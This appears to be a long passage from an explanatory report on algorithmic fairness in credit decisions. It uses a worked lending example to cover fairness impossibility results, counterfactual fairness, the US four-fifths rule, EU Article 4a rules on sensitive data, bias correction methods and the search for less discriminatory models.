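If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds of the base rate, differs whenever the base rates do, so the false positive rates must differ too. At the lender, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in group A and 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in group B. With a precision of 94.7% and a false negative rate of 10% in both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of 20% and 7.5%.

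In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A score with the same precision and false negative rate for both groups would therefore have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. This gap can arise without programming error or prejudice, but that does not mean it is acceptable.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if prediction is perfect, because every error rate is then zero and precision is 100% in each group.

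Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a parallel result for scores, which does not depend on any threshold. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in each group, and the average score among people who do not have it is also the same in each group. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a score can meet all three only in the same two cases, equal base rates or perfect prediction.

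The lender's decisions can therefore have equal error rates in both groups even though its scores are unequal. Suppose its model gives only two calibrated scores in each group, one to everyone the lender approves and one to everyone it refuses. The scores are 0.947 and 0.333 in group A, and 0.871 and 0.158 in group B. The average score of people who would repay is 0.89 in group A and 0.80 in group B. If the lender also used the score to set interest rates, creditworthy people in group B would pay more on average than those in group A, even though the lender approves both equally often.

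Setting a separate threshold for each group does not remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 changes its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, close to the first group's rates. But by Chouldechova's identity, the second group's precision then falls from 68.5% to about 54%, while the first group's remains 73.1%.

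### How much the conflict matters in practice

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few organisations need. If the lender accepts gaps of up to five percentage points, it could satisfy both equal error rates and equal precision. It would have to approve 15% of group B's non-repayers instead of 20%, while still approving 90% of the group's repayers, which again requires a better model for group B. Precision in group B would then be 90.0%, 4.7 points below group A's, and the group's approval rate would fall to 60%.

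How close the measures can come to equality across groups depends mostly on the base rates. If these were 80% and 78%, the lender's present error rates would produce a precision gap of only about 0.6 points. The conflict is therefore serious for some decisions and trivial for others, so an organisation should calculate its size before giving up on a measure because of the theorems.

A more fundamental reply is that the base rates may result from injustice. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) describes two opposed views of differences between groups. On one view, they reflect effort, talent or choice, so decision-makers should predict accurately and accept unequal results. On the other, they result from systemic barriers, such as racism and unequal access to education, so intervention is needed.

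This reply covers two different problems. The first is that the records may be wrong. Suppose 200 of the 800 people in group B whom the lender counts as bad risks would repay. The true base rate would then be 70%, and a system with error rates of 10% and 20% would have a precision gap of 3.4 points instead of 7.6. In that case, better data would remove part of the conflict.

But the records may also be accurate for people whom employers have underpaid for years. Better data will not help in that case, and the arithmetic holds however the difference arose. The injustice weakens the case for treating the 60% as a neutral fact about group B. Still, it does not mean the lender should equalise approvals, because the extra defaults would mostly harm the people the policy is meant to help. Smaller loans or lower interest might serve them better, though a fairness measure applied only to approvals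 would not capture that benefit.

Rahman and colleagues propose letting the people concerned assign weights to eight fairness measures and to accuracy, then optimising the model for the weighted combination. They tested this on four datasets, including one on German credit. The method makes the trade-offs visible, but someone still has to decide whose weights count. A model can also have a good weighted total and still do badly on one measure, so a requirement needs a separate limit for each measure that matters.

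### Counterfactual fairness

The group measures do not say whether a particular applicant would have got a different decision as a member of the other group. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition for this in 2017, called counterfactual fairness. A decision about a person in group B, about whom the lender knows the facts x, is counterfactually fair if:

P(D would be 1 if the person were in A, given x and B) = P(D would be 1 if the person were in B, given x and B)

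Counterfactual fairness is a stricter test than changing the group in the applicant's file and running the model again. A lender that never gives its model the applicant's group would always pass that simpler test, because the model's inputs would not change. Counterfactual fairness also requires changing whatever the group membership has caused, such as a lower income.

The calculation needs a causal model, which is a diagram of the influences between factors, with an equation for each influence. An analyst first uses the applicant's data to estimate background factors that do not depend on the group, such as skill and luck. The analyst then changes the applicant's group, keeps those background factors fixed, and recalculates everything the group affects, including the score.

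Suppose the applicant with a score of 0.68 belongs to group B. One analyst's causal model implies that the same person in group A would earn €200 a month more, which would raise the score to 0.71 and get the application approved, so the refusal is unfair by this definition. Another analyst attributes only half of the income difference to group membership. The score then rises only to 0.695, the lender still refuses, and the decision counts as fair.

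The lender's records are not enough to determine which analyst is right, because nobody ever observes the same person in both groups. Experiments and outside research on pay can make one model more plausible, but some assumptions will remain untested. For characteristics such as ethnic origin, it is also unclear what it would mean to change the characteristic and leave the rest of the person the same.

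This makes counterfactual fairness hard to use as a pass-or-fail requirement. It is more useful during design, because drawing the diagram forces the lender to state why it thinks income differs between the groups and whether it considers it legitimate for that difference to lead to refusals.

### The US four-fifths rule

Many developers avoid these choices by using a threshold from US employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 62 / 76 = 0.816, so it would pass.

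The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal bodies adopted the guidelines in 1978: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission. The guidelines cover hiring, promotion and similar decisions, so the lender's 0.816 has no official status under them. Computer scientists later applied the 0.8 threshold more widely. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) used it in a formal definition of disparate impact, and Rahman and colleagues express their measures as ratios, which can be compared with the same threshold.

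The original text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), allows exceptions in both directions. Smaller differences may still amount to adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms" or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. Larger differences may not amount to adverse impact if, for example, they are based on small numbers. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ, not a separate theory of discrimination.

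A low ratio also does not decide a case. Under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, a claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The four-fifths rule helps only with the first step, as a way to choose which practices to examine more closely.

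It would make a poor definition of fairness because it does not depend on which applicants are qualified. Suppose the lender replaced its model for group B with a lottery that approved 1,216 of the 2,000 applicants. The ratio would be exactly 0.80, which passes. But the lender would refuse about 470 creditworthy people in the group instead of 120, and about 486 borrowers would default instead of 160. The better model for group B described earlier would fail with a ratio of 0.79, even though all its gaps in error rates and precision are within five points.

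The result also depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. The lender refuses 24% of group A and 38% of group B, so group B's members are 1.6 times as likely to be refused. That sounds much worse than the approval ratio of 0.816 for the same decisions.

As of early December 2026 the guidelines remain in the federal code, but the US government is trying to get rid of them. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office objects that they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, disparate impact should only help to uncover practices likely to involve intentional discrimination.

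The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, which is now under review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC had earlier taken down its 2023 guidance on testing AI hiring tools for adverse impact, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

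Employers still have to consider disparate impact for now. On 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, a White House office extended approval for the guidelines' data collection until June 2029, and DirectEmployers (2026) advises federal contractors to treat their collection of applicant data as fully in effect. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that private claimants can still sue over disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that some state laws may also require employers to keep the data. An employer that stopped calculating selection rates now would save little and might lack evidence in a later lawsuit.

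### A procedure for choosing

An organisation should first write down both kinds of error, whom each harms and how badly. If the main harm is that people are denied a benefit they deserve, as in lending or hiring, equal opportunity is the natural choice. If the main harm is an unjustified burden, such as a fraud investigation, the organisation should compare how often innocent people in each group are flagged and how often the flags are correct. These two comparisons can conflict, so the organisation must decide in advance which takes priority, as must a welfare office such as Amsterdam's when it screens claims. Calibration becomes important when staff use the score for more than a yes-or-no decision.

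The choice also depends on how reliable the labels are, because every measure in the table except equal selection rates requires knowing the true outcome. If an employer's labels record whom past managers promoted, equal error rates mean only that the model agrees with those managers equally often in each group. The employer should then find a better label or give more weight to selection rates.

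The lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate equal opportunity. It can calculate precision from its own records, but precision doesn't measure wrongful refusals. If wrongful refusals are the harm that matters, the lender should still use equal opportunity.

Finally, the organisation checks which measure the law uses. The lender has to track its approval ratio because of disparate impact claims, even though it has chosen another measure. The law also restricts the remedies. Approving a member of group B with a score of 0.68 while refusing a member of group A with the same score treats them differently because of their group, which on its face is disparate treatment in the US and direct discrimination in the EU. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance.

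The procedure leads the lender to choose equal opportunity. It also shows that the requirement is incomplete, because a limit of 12% in each group would allow the lender to refuse 2% of creditworthy people in group A and 12% in group B. The lender therefore adds that the two rates may differ by at most three percentage points, and testers will have to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. The lender also reports precision and the approval ratio every quarter without requiring equality between the groups on either measure, and the board records why it accepted those differences.

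## Data, protected characteristics and model fitting

The lender checks its fairness requirement by comparing its decisions with a record of who repaid. If that record measures the wrong thing, the lender can pass the test and still refuse people it should approve. Developers therefore have to check the label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, before they change the inputs or correct the model.

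### When the label is wrong

The standard example is a commercial algorithm that helped to select US patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The extra care was for the sickest people, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to treatment. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

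The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a calibration test on cost would not have revealed the problem. The usual corrections would not have fixed it, because they would also have compared the predictions with cost. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer on a new label that combined cost with health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

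The lender could make a similar mistake by recording anyone who misses a payment date as a non-repayer. This could explain the earlier example, in which 200 of group B's 800 recorded non-repayers would in fact repay. The system approves 20% of those 200 people and refuses the other 160. In total, 1,400 people in group B would repay, and the lender refuses 280 of them (120 + 160), or 20%. The lender's own test shows 10% because it counts only the 120 refusals among recorded repayers. A correction based on the recorded label would treat every approval of a late payer as an error.

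To catch this, the lender can write down what the decision is for and list the ways the recorded outcome might depart from that purpose more in one group than in another. It can then check a sample. If it followed 100 recorded non-repayers from each group for another year, about 25 of those in group B would have paid in full by the end.

### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

The lender never tells its model which group an applicant belongs to, but other inputs carry some of that information. Suppose three traits, such as a particular postcode, type of employer and short credit history, are each twice as common in group B as in group A, and vary independently within each group. A fifth of all applicants belong to group B, so the odds that an applicant does are 1 to 4. If the applicant has one of these traits, the odds rise to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. With all three, they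 rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. An analyst who examines the inputs one at a time could consider each a weak proxy and miss their combined effect.

Lenders commonly examine inputs one at a time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and suppliers about how US lenders test for discrimination. Many lenders sort inputs into a red list of forbidden inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need analysis, and a green list of inputs clearly related to creditworthiness. If a model still produces a disparity, developers usually try "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and see what changes. One engineer called this an old-school method that no longer works. It works poorly when several inputs carry the same information, because the model can still get that information from the inputs that remain.

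A better check is to train a second model to guess the applicant's group from all the inputs together. If it does much better than chance, the inputs jointly act as a proxy. This does not settle whether the lender should remove them, because an input such as income can reveal group membership and also help predict repayment. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, used hiring data to test eight off-the-shelf tools that build models automatically, and found that they do little to help users detect proxies.

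Correcting an input can be better than removing it. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which puts older applicants at a disadvantage because it ignores differences in tax rates. A lender that adjusts for the higher value of untaxed income keeps the useful information and reduces the disadvantage.

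Deleting group membership also prevents the lender from measuring the disparity. Without a record of each applicant's group, it cannot calculate the rate of wrongful refusals in group B or check whether it has met its 12% limit. The lender has to withhold group membership from the model but keep it available to testers.

### Who may hold sensitive data under Article 4a

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the lender can test for disparities between men and women under the ordinary rules. To test for disparities by ethnic origin or disability, it needs a specific legal basis, which Article 4a of the AI Act provides. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that also postponed the high-risk duties, added that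 article.

The Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union explains in a recital that harmful bias can also come from deployers' actions and from systems outside the high-risk class, such as some tools that score applications for public permits. A lender that buys its model can therefore now use the permission to test it on its own applicants. The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare before December 2027.

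Providers of high-risk systems may use the data only "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10. The others must show that detecting and correcting bias is strictly necessary because the biases are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not require them to look for bias.

Strict necessity limits both how much data the lender may use and what it may use them for. If a sample of applicants gives a precise enough estimate, the lender should not collect everyone's ethnic origin. It also may not reuse the data for marketing. The article does not give the lender power to make applicants answer, and those who decline may differ from those who respond.

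Six safeguards apply to every organisation that relies on the article. The right-hand column shows how the lender could put each into practice.

| Safeguard in Article 4a | The lender's design |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job | A written comparison of the alternatives, with the reason each one fails |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, up-to-date security and pseudonymisation | A separate store with random keys instead of names, unconnected to the credit system |
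| (c) Strict, documented access for authorised people bound to confidentiality | Two named analysts and a log of every access |
| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Tests run inside the lender's own systems, and only totals leave the store |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | A deletion date on every record, with automatic erasure |
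| (f) A record of why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do | An entry in the data protection register, with a copy in the assurance case |

### A testing service that returns only totals

Applicants can choose to answer a question about ethnic origin on a separate page that neither the model nor the reviewer receives. The lender asks before the decision because people who have just been refused may be less willing to answer. The answer goes into the store under a random key. To test a model, a developer sends the service a list of keys with each person's decision and repayment outcome. The service matches the keys to the groups and returns only totals, such as 120 wrongful refusals among 1,200 creditworthy people in group B.

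Totals can still reveal information about individuals. A developer could request figures for 500 people and then for the same list without one of them, and the difference would show that person's group. The service should therefore withhold small counts, reject lists that are almost identical and limit the number of tests. One lender in Black and colleagues' interviews gives its developers an automatic bias estimator but caps the number of runs, because its lawyer feared that someone could run 150 versions and recover the demographic information indirectly.

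The opposite mistake is to tell developers too little. At some of the lenders in the study, only a separate compliance team could see the results. An engineer said developers were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it, which led to slow rounds of failed attempts. Giving developers totals by group avoids this without giving them access to anyone's ethnic origin.

The lender waits 12 months to learn who repaid, so it needs to keep each quarter's group data for slightly longer. It can then delete the individual records and keep the totals. If it corrects a bias earlier, safeguard (e) seems to require earlier deletion, even though the lender still has to check that the correction lasts. The safest approach is to collect new data for later checks rather than keep the old records indefinitely.

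### Inferring the group when no data exist

US lenders generally lack self-reported race data except for mortgages. According to Black and colleagues, many use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and members of group B are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The surname gives odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying these by three gives odds of 2 to 1, or an estimated 67% chance that the applicant belongs to group B.

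Errors in these estimates distort the results. Suppose the method labels 80% of group B correctly but also labels 10% of group A as B. The people labelled B are then 1,600 from group B and 800 from group A. If the errors are unrelated to the decisions, the lender approves 66.7% of those labelled B and 75.3% of those labelled A. The measured gap is 8.6 percentage points instead of the true 14, and the measured approval ratio is 0.886 instead of 0.816.

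The errors may also be related to factors that affect lending decisions. The method tends to miss members of group B who live in areas where group A is the majority. If those people are richer than the rest of group B, leaving them out could make the measured gap too large. Before relying on the estimates, the lender should compare them with self-reported answers from a sample of its own applicants.

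BISG also does not cover most protected characteristics, and disability is especially hard to infer. Black and colleagues add that regulators' acceptance of BISG gave lenders a reason not to ask applicants for better data. In the EU, an inferred ethnic origin is probably still sensitive data, so a lender that inferred it would still be bound by Article 4a.

### Correcting the model before, during and after training

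Suppose the lender retrains its model, and the new version wrongly refuses 512 creditworthy applicants in group A (8%) and 192 in group B (16%). Group B's rate exceeds the 12% limit, and the eight-point difference between the groups exceeds the limit of three percentage points.

**Before training**, developers can change the data. The best change is often to collect more cases from the group with the worse predictions or to repair a faulty input. Another is reweighting, which Amsterdam also used for its welfare model. Each training case gets a weight that makes group and outcome statistically independent:

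weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

Of the lender's cases, 80% are in group A, 76% end in repayment, and 64% are group A repayers. Each group A repayer gets a weight of 0.80 × 0.76 / 0.64 = 0.95.

| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 6,400 | 0.95 | 6,080 |
| Group A, did not repay | 1,600 | 1.20 | 1,920 |
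| Group B, repaid | 1,200 | 1.27 | 1,520 |
| Group B, did not repay | 800 | 0.60 | 480 |

In the weighted data, 76% of each group repays. During training, a mistake about a repayer in group B counts more than twice as much as a mistake about a non-repayer in the same group.

If the inputs fully identify a person's group and the model fits the weighted data perfectly, reweighting multiplies the predicted odds of repayment by 1.27 / 0.60 = 2.11 in group B and by 0.95 / 1.20 = 0.79 in group A. A threshold of 0.70 then accepts people in group B whose true repayment probability is at least 52.5%, but people in group A only if theirs is at least 74.7%. Reweighting can thus have the same effect as a separate, hidden threshold for each group. If the inputs carry no information about group membership among people with the same outcome, the weights cancel out and the predictions do not change.

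Reweighting also pushes the model towards equal selection rates, whereas the lender chose equal opportunity. It might reduce wrongful refusals in group B by the right amount, but only by chance, and it makes the scores less calibrated.

**During training**, developers can make the requirement a constraint on the model. Training software normally searches for the model with the fewest or least serious errors. In constrained training, it searches for the best model that keeps wrongful refusals at or below 12% in each group and the difference between groups at or below three percentage points. One method adds a penalty for any breach and increases it until the breach disappears.

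Most software replaces the count of refusals with a smooth approximation, because a count jumps whenever a score crosses the threshold. Gillis and colleagues warn that such approximations can miss better models and make an avoidable disparity look unavoidable. Their own method counts errors exactly, but it takes much more computation and covers only linear models, which add up weighted inputs. They also reject methods that choose randomly between models for each decision, because a refused applicant could keep reapplying until approved.

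**After training**, the lender can control error rates directly by setting a separate threshold for each group, without retraining the model. It might keep 0.70 for group A and lower group B's threshold until wrongful refusals fall from 16% to 10%. The lender would then approve 72 more creditworthy people, though some additional borrowers would default.

The legal risk is greatest here because the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides. As the previous section explained, two people with the same score would get different decisions because of their group. Article 4a is a doubtful basis for using ethnic origin this way, since the lender would need the data for every future decision and so could hardly delete them once it had corrected the bias.

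Reweighting and constrained training use group data only while developers build the model, which makes them easier to defend. Many US lenders avoid using group data even at this stage. Black and colleagues found that firms often read the ban on disparate treatment as a ban on any use of protected characteristics in development, a reading the researchers reject. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the state rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

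### Levelling down

The lender could also equalise the error rates by treating group A worse. If it raised that group's threshold until it refused 16% of creditworthy applicants, it would turn away another 512 people and help nobody in group B. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), and argue that it is a common result of methods that measure fairness only as a difference between groups. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and that many do not serve the reason for wanting equality.

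The lender's 12% limit rules out the extreme case, but its three-point limit on the difference still creates an incentive for a smaller version of it. A model with wrongful refusal rates of 8% for group A and 12% for the other group breaches the three-point limit. The easiest way to comply is to raise group A's rate to 9%, which means refusing 64 more creditworthy people without benefiting anyone.

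Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up", in which developers set a minimum standard for every group and improve the results of those below it. The lender can adopt this by requiring that no correction raise one group's rate of wrongful refusals unless it lowers the other's. This still allows trade-offs in which one group gains and the other loses. For example, if the lender has money for only a fixed number of loans, approving more people in group B means approving fewer in group A.

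### How to search for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The claimant in a US disparate impact case usually has to prove that one exists, but *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward ways to find one require the trained model or much of its training data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that businesses should therefore have a duty to make reasonable efforts to search for one.

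A search is possible because developers can often train many models with similar accuracy that treat some applicants, and therefore some groups, differently. For its US mortgages, the lender would proceed as follows:

1. It records the disparity it wants to reduce (here the approval gap of 14 percentage points), the data and the loss of performance it will accept.
2. It trains candidates with different random starting points, samples of the data, inputs, settings and types of model.
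3. It discards every candidate that loses too much performance.
4. It picks the candidate with the smallest gap on a set of evaluation data that played no part in training.
5. It stops when further candidates are unlikely to bring a worthwhile improvement.
6. It tests the chosen model once on fresh data and keeps a record of the candidates it rejected.

Regulators have never specified how much loss of performance is permitted. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three thresholds that lenders use: a loss of one to two percentage points, a result within the current model's margin of error, or a result better than an earlier version of the system. Other lenders accept no loss. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees objected that the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. The objection is strong, because a loss too small to justify retraining is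 hard to present as a business necessity.

Overall accuracy is a crude way to set the limit. A loss of one percentage point means 100 more wrong decisions among the lender's 10,000 applicants. If all 100 were bad loans, defaults would rise by 21%, from 480 to 580. Gillis and colleagues instead limit each kind of error separately. The lender might allow at most 760 wrongful refusals, the present number, and 500 bad loans.

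*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop searching, which compares the cost of training one more model with the improvement it is likely to bring. The rule multiplies the largest possible improvement by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far. Suppose the lender's best candidate has a gap of 12 percentage points, so the largest possible improvement is 12 points. The lender will stop when the expected gain is below 0.05 points, which corresponds to one approval among group B's 2,000 applicants. It can stop once it is 95% confident that the next model has at most a 0.42% chance of doing better (0.05 / 12), which takes more than 700 models. That is manageable for a small model but may be expensive for a large one.

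In practice, many lenders do far less. Some lenders in Black and colleagues' study trained thousands of candidate models, but most relied on drop-one analysis, and one engineer said many mainly wanted to look credible to the regulator. Business teams could also reject a better model if they were willing to accept the legal risk. Interviewees said regular examinations by regulators motivated this work more than lawsuits did.

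That pressure has since weakened. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has joined the consumer finance bureau in ending disparate-impact enforcement. In October two organisations sued to overturn the bureau's new rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

### How much disparity a search can remove

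Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple search on two public datasets. They retrained each type of model up to 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on evaluation data, and measured the gap again on new data. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gap fell for every type of model compared with the average candidate, by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees but by at most one point for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also performed slightly better, while the logistic regression models performed slightly worse. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search produced no statistically significant improvement.

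Gillis and colleagues searched more systematically, measuring discrimination by the gap in wrongful refusals. They combined three datasets, two types of original model and three situations, such as a lender tightening its credit policy, which gave 18 audits. In each, they looked for the linear model with the smallest gap among those that kept both kinds of error at about the original model's level. They found a less discriminatory model in all 18 audits, and in 15 its gap was also smaller than the original model's on new data.

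The best result on new data was for a set of credit applications, where the gap between people with long and short credit files fell from 10.2% to 2.3%. In the data used for the search, it had fallen by more, from 13.9% to 3.3%. The overall rate of wrongful refusals on the new data rose from 51.2% to 52.1%, so at least one of the two groups was worse off.

The business results held up less well on new data than the fairness gains. The replacement models approved a larger share of defaulters than the originals in 15 of the 18 audits. The increase was sometimes only a fraction of a percentage point, but in one German audit, which used a dataset of only 1,000 people, the share rose from 21.3% to 62.3%. A lender could not call that model as good as the original. A search for replacement models therefore has to test both performance and fairness on new data.

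Larger experiments by Hays and colleagues suggest that the first few dozen models bring most of the benefit. Across three datasets and three types of model, the difference between the highest and lowest disparity was often about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. However, the researchers trained their models on samples of 3,000 people, while lenders may have records on millions. With that much data, retrained models would probably be more alike, so choosing between them would help less.

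### Why a search cannot prove that no better model exists

A stopping rule applies only to the training process that produced the candidates. If the lender trained 700 decision trees on the same inputs, it has learned little about whether neural networks, new inputs or a different label would work better. Gillis and colleagues can sometimes prove that no better linear model exists for a particular dataset, but there may still be a better nonlinear one. Laufer and colleagues, like Gillis and colleagues, take the label as given, so neither search would have found the fault in the health care algorithm.

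*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test that assumes no alternative can improve fairness or either group's accuracy without worsening another of these three measures. Enough contrary evidence can refute this assumption, but a failure to refute it may only mean that the dataset is too small.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This gives lenders only a limited excuse, because when the full population is known, an efficient method can get very close to the best answer.

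A claimant can make the opposite mistake by proposing an alternative that works only in hindsight. If someone knew in advance who would repay, they could approve all 7,600 repayers and 400 of group B's non-repayers. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 80%, with no wrongful refusals and fewer bad loans than the lender's 480. But no model can predict repayment that accurately from application forms. A complex model can also look excellent on past cases because it has memorised them. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should ask whether an alternative is reasonably likely to work on new applicants.

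They also advise against punishing a lender because a candidate model it rejected later turns out to be less discriminatory. In their random forest tests on the Adult data, the candidate that looked best on the evaluation data was also best on new data in only 30% to 37% of cases. The lender's assurance case should therefore list the models it trained, with their inputs and limits, and state that it found no better one among them.

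## Consistency: deciding like cases alike

The lender could meet its limits on wrongful refusals and still give the same applicant different answers on Monday and Tuesday. Consistency, deciding like cases alike, covers four requirements, and a system can meet one while failing the others.

| Requirement | What it demands | The lender's test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same application gets the same decision every time | Run 1,000 old applications twice and count the decisions that differ |
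| Individual fairness | Similar applicants get similar outcomes | Change details that should not matter and see whether the decision changes |
| Stability under retraining | A new version of the model does not reshuffle decisions without good reason | Run last quarter's applications through both versions and count the changes |
| Comparability over time | An application that would succeed in March also succeeds in September, unless the lender has a recorded reason | Run a fixed set of invented applications every month and explain each change |

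An ordinary credit model is a fixed formula, so it easily passes the repeatability test, but it may decide many of the same cases differently after the lender retrains it. A language model can fail even the repeatability test.

### Individual fairness as a bound

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined individual fairness as a limit on how far two people's outcomes may differ:

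difference in outcome between x and y ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y, which is small if they are alike for the purpose of the decision, and L is a constant. The outcome is a probability, such as the chance of approval. Dwork and colleagues set L to 1, so if two applicants are 0.02 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most two percentage points.

A hard threshold breaks this rule. Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 0.60 for small loans and measures distance by the difference in scores. The probability of approval is 0 for an applicant who scores 0.599 and 1 for an applicant who scores 0.601. These probabilities differ by 1 and the scores differ by 0.002, so L would have to be at least 500. For scores of 0.5999 and 0.6001, L would have to be at least 5,000. No constant is large enough for every pair of applicants, however accurate the model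 is.

To satisfy the bound, the lender could raise the chance of approval gradually, from zero at a score of 0.55 to 100% at 0.65. L is then 10, and the two applicants have chances of 49% and 51%. But two people with identical files could then get different answers by chance, so the lender would achieve individual fairness but its decisions would no longer be repeatable. It could avoid this randomness by varying the size of the loan with the score. It could also send everyone between 0.55 and 0.65 to a reviewer, although this creates two new cutoffs for who gets a review.

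Choosing how to measure the distance between applicants is harder. Using the model's own score assumes that the model is right about who is alike, which is part of what the test should check. Suppose two applicants have the same income, but one spent last year caring for a child. The lender may treat them differently if the distance counts gaps in employment, but must treat them alike if it ignores those gaps. Whoever defines the distance therefore decides, before the test is run, whether such a gap can justify different treatment.

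Dwork and colleagues say that obtaining a suitable distance metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the metric to be public and open to revision, and they suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions another proposal, in which a human arbiter judges similarity.

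Checking consistency also has practical limits. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) notes that a monitor might have to compare each input with every other. The lender's 10,000 applicants alone form almost 50 million pairs. Inputs are also only representations of people, so someone who has just arrived from abroad and someone who has never borrowed may have identical, empty credit files.

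The lender's test in the table is therefore much narrower than the definition. It changes only a listed set of details that should not matter, such as whether applicants state their pay by month or by year.

Individual fairness also does not replace the group measures. Dwork and colleagues prove that the bound guarantees similar selection rates only if the two groups are close under the chosen distance. If group B has lower incomes and the distance depends on income, the bound allows the lender's gap of 14 percentage points in approvals.

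### When equally accurate models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give some individuals different decisions. Suppose the lender has two candidate models that each decide 8,500 of 10,000 applications correctly but disagree about 1,000. Exactly one model is right in each disputed case, and since they are equally accurate, each is right in 500. Both models are wrong about another 1,000 applicants. Whichever model the lender installs, 500 of the disputed applicants get the wrong decision, but the choice determines which 500. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model, and the error rates for groups A and B may not either.

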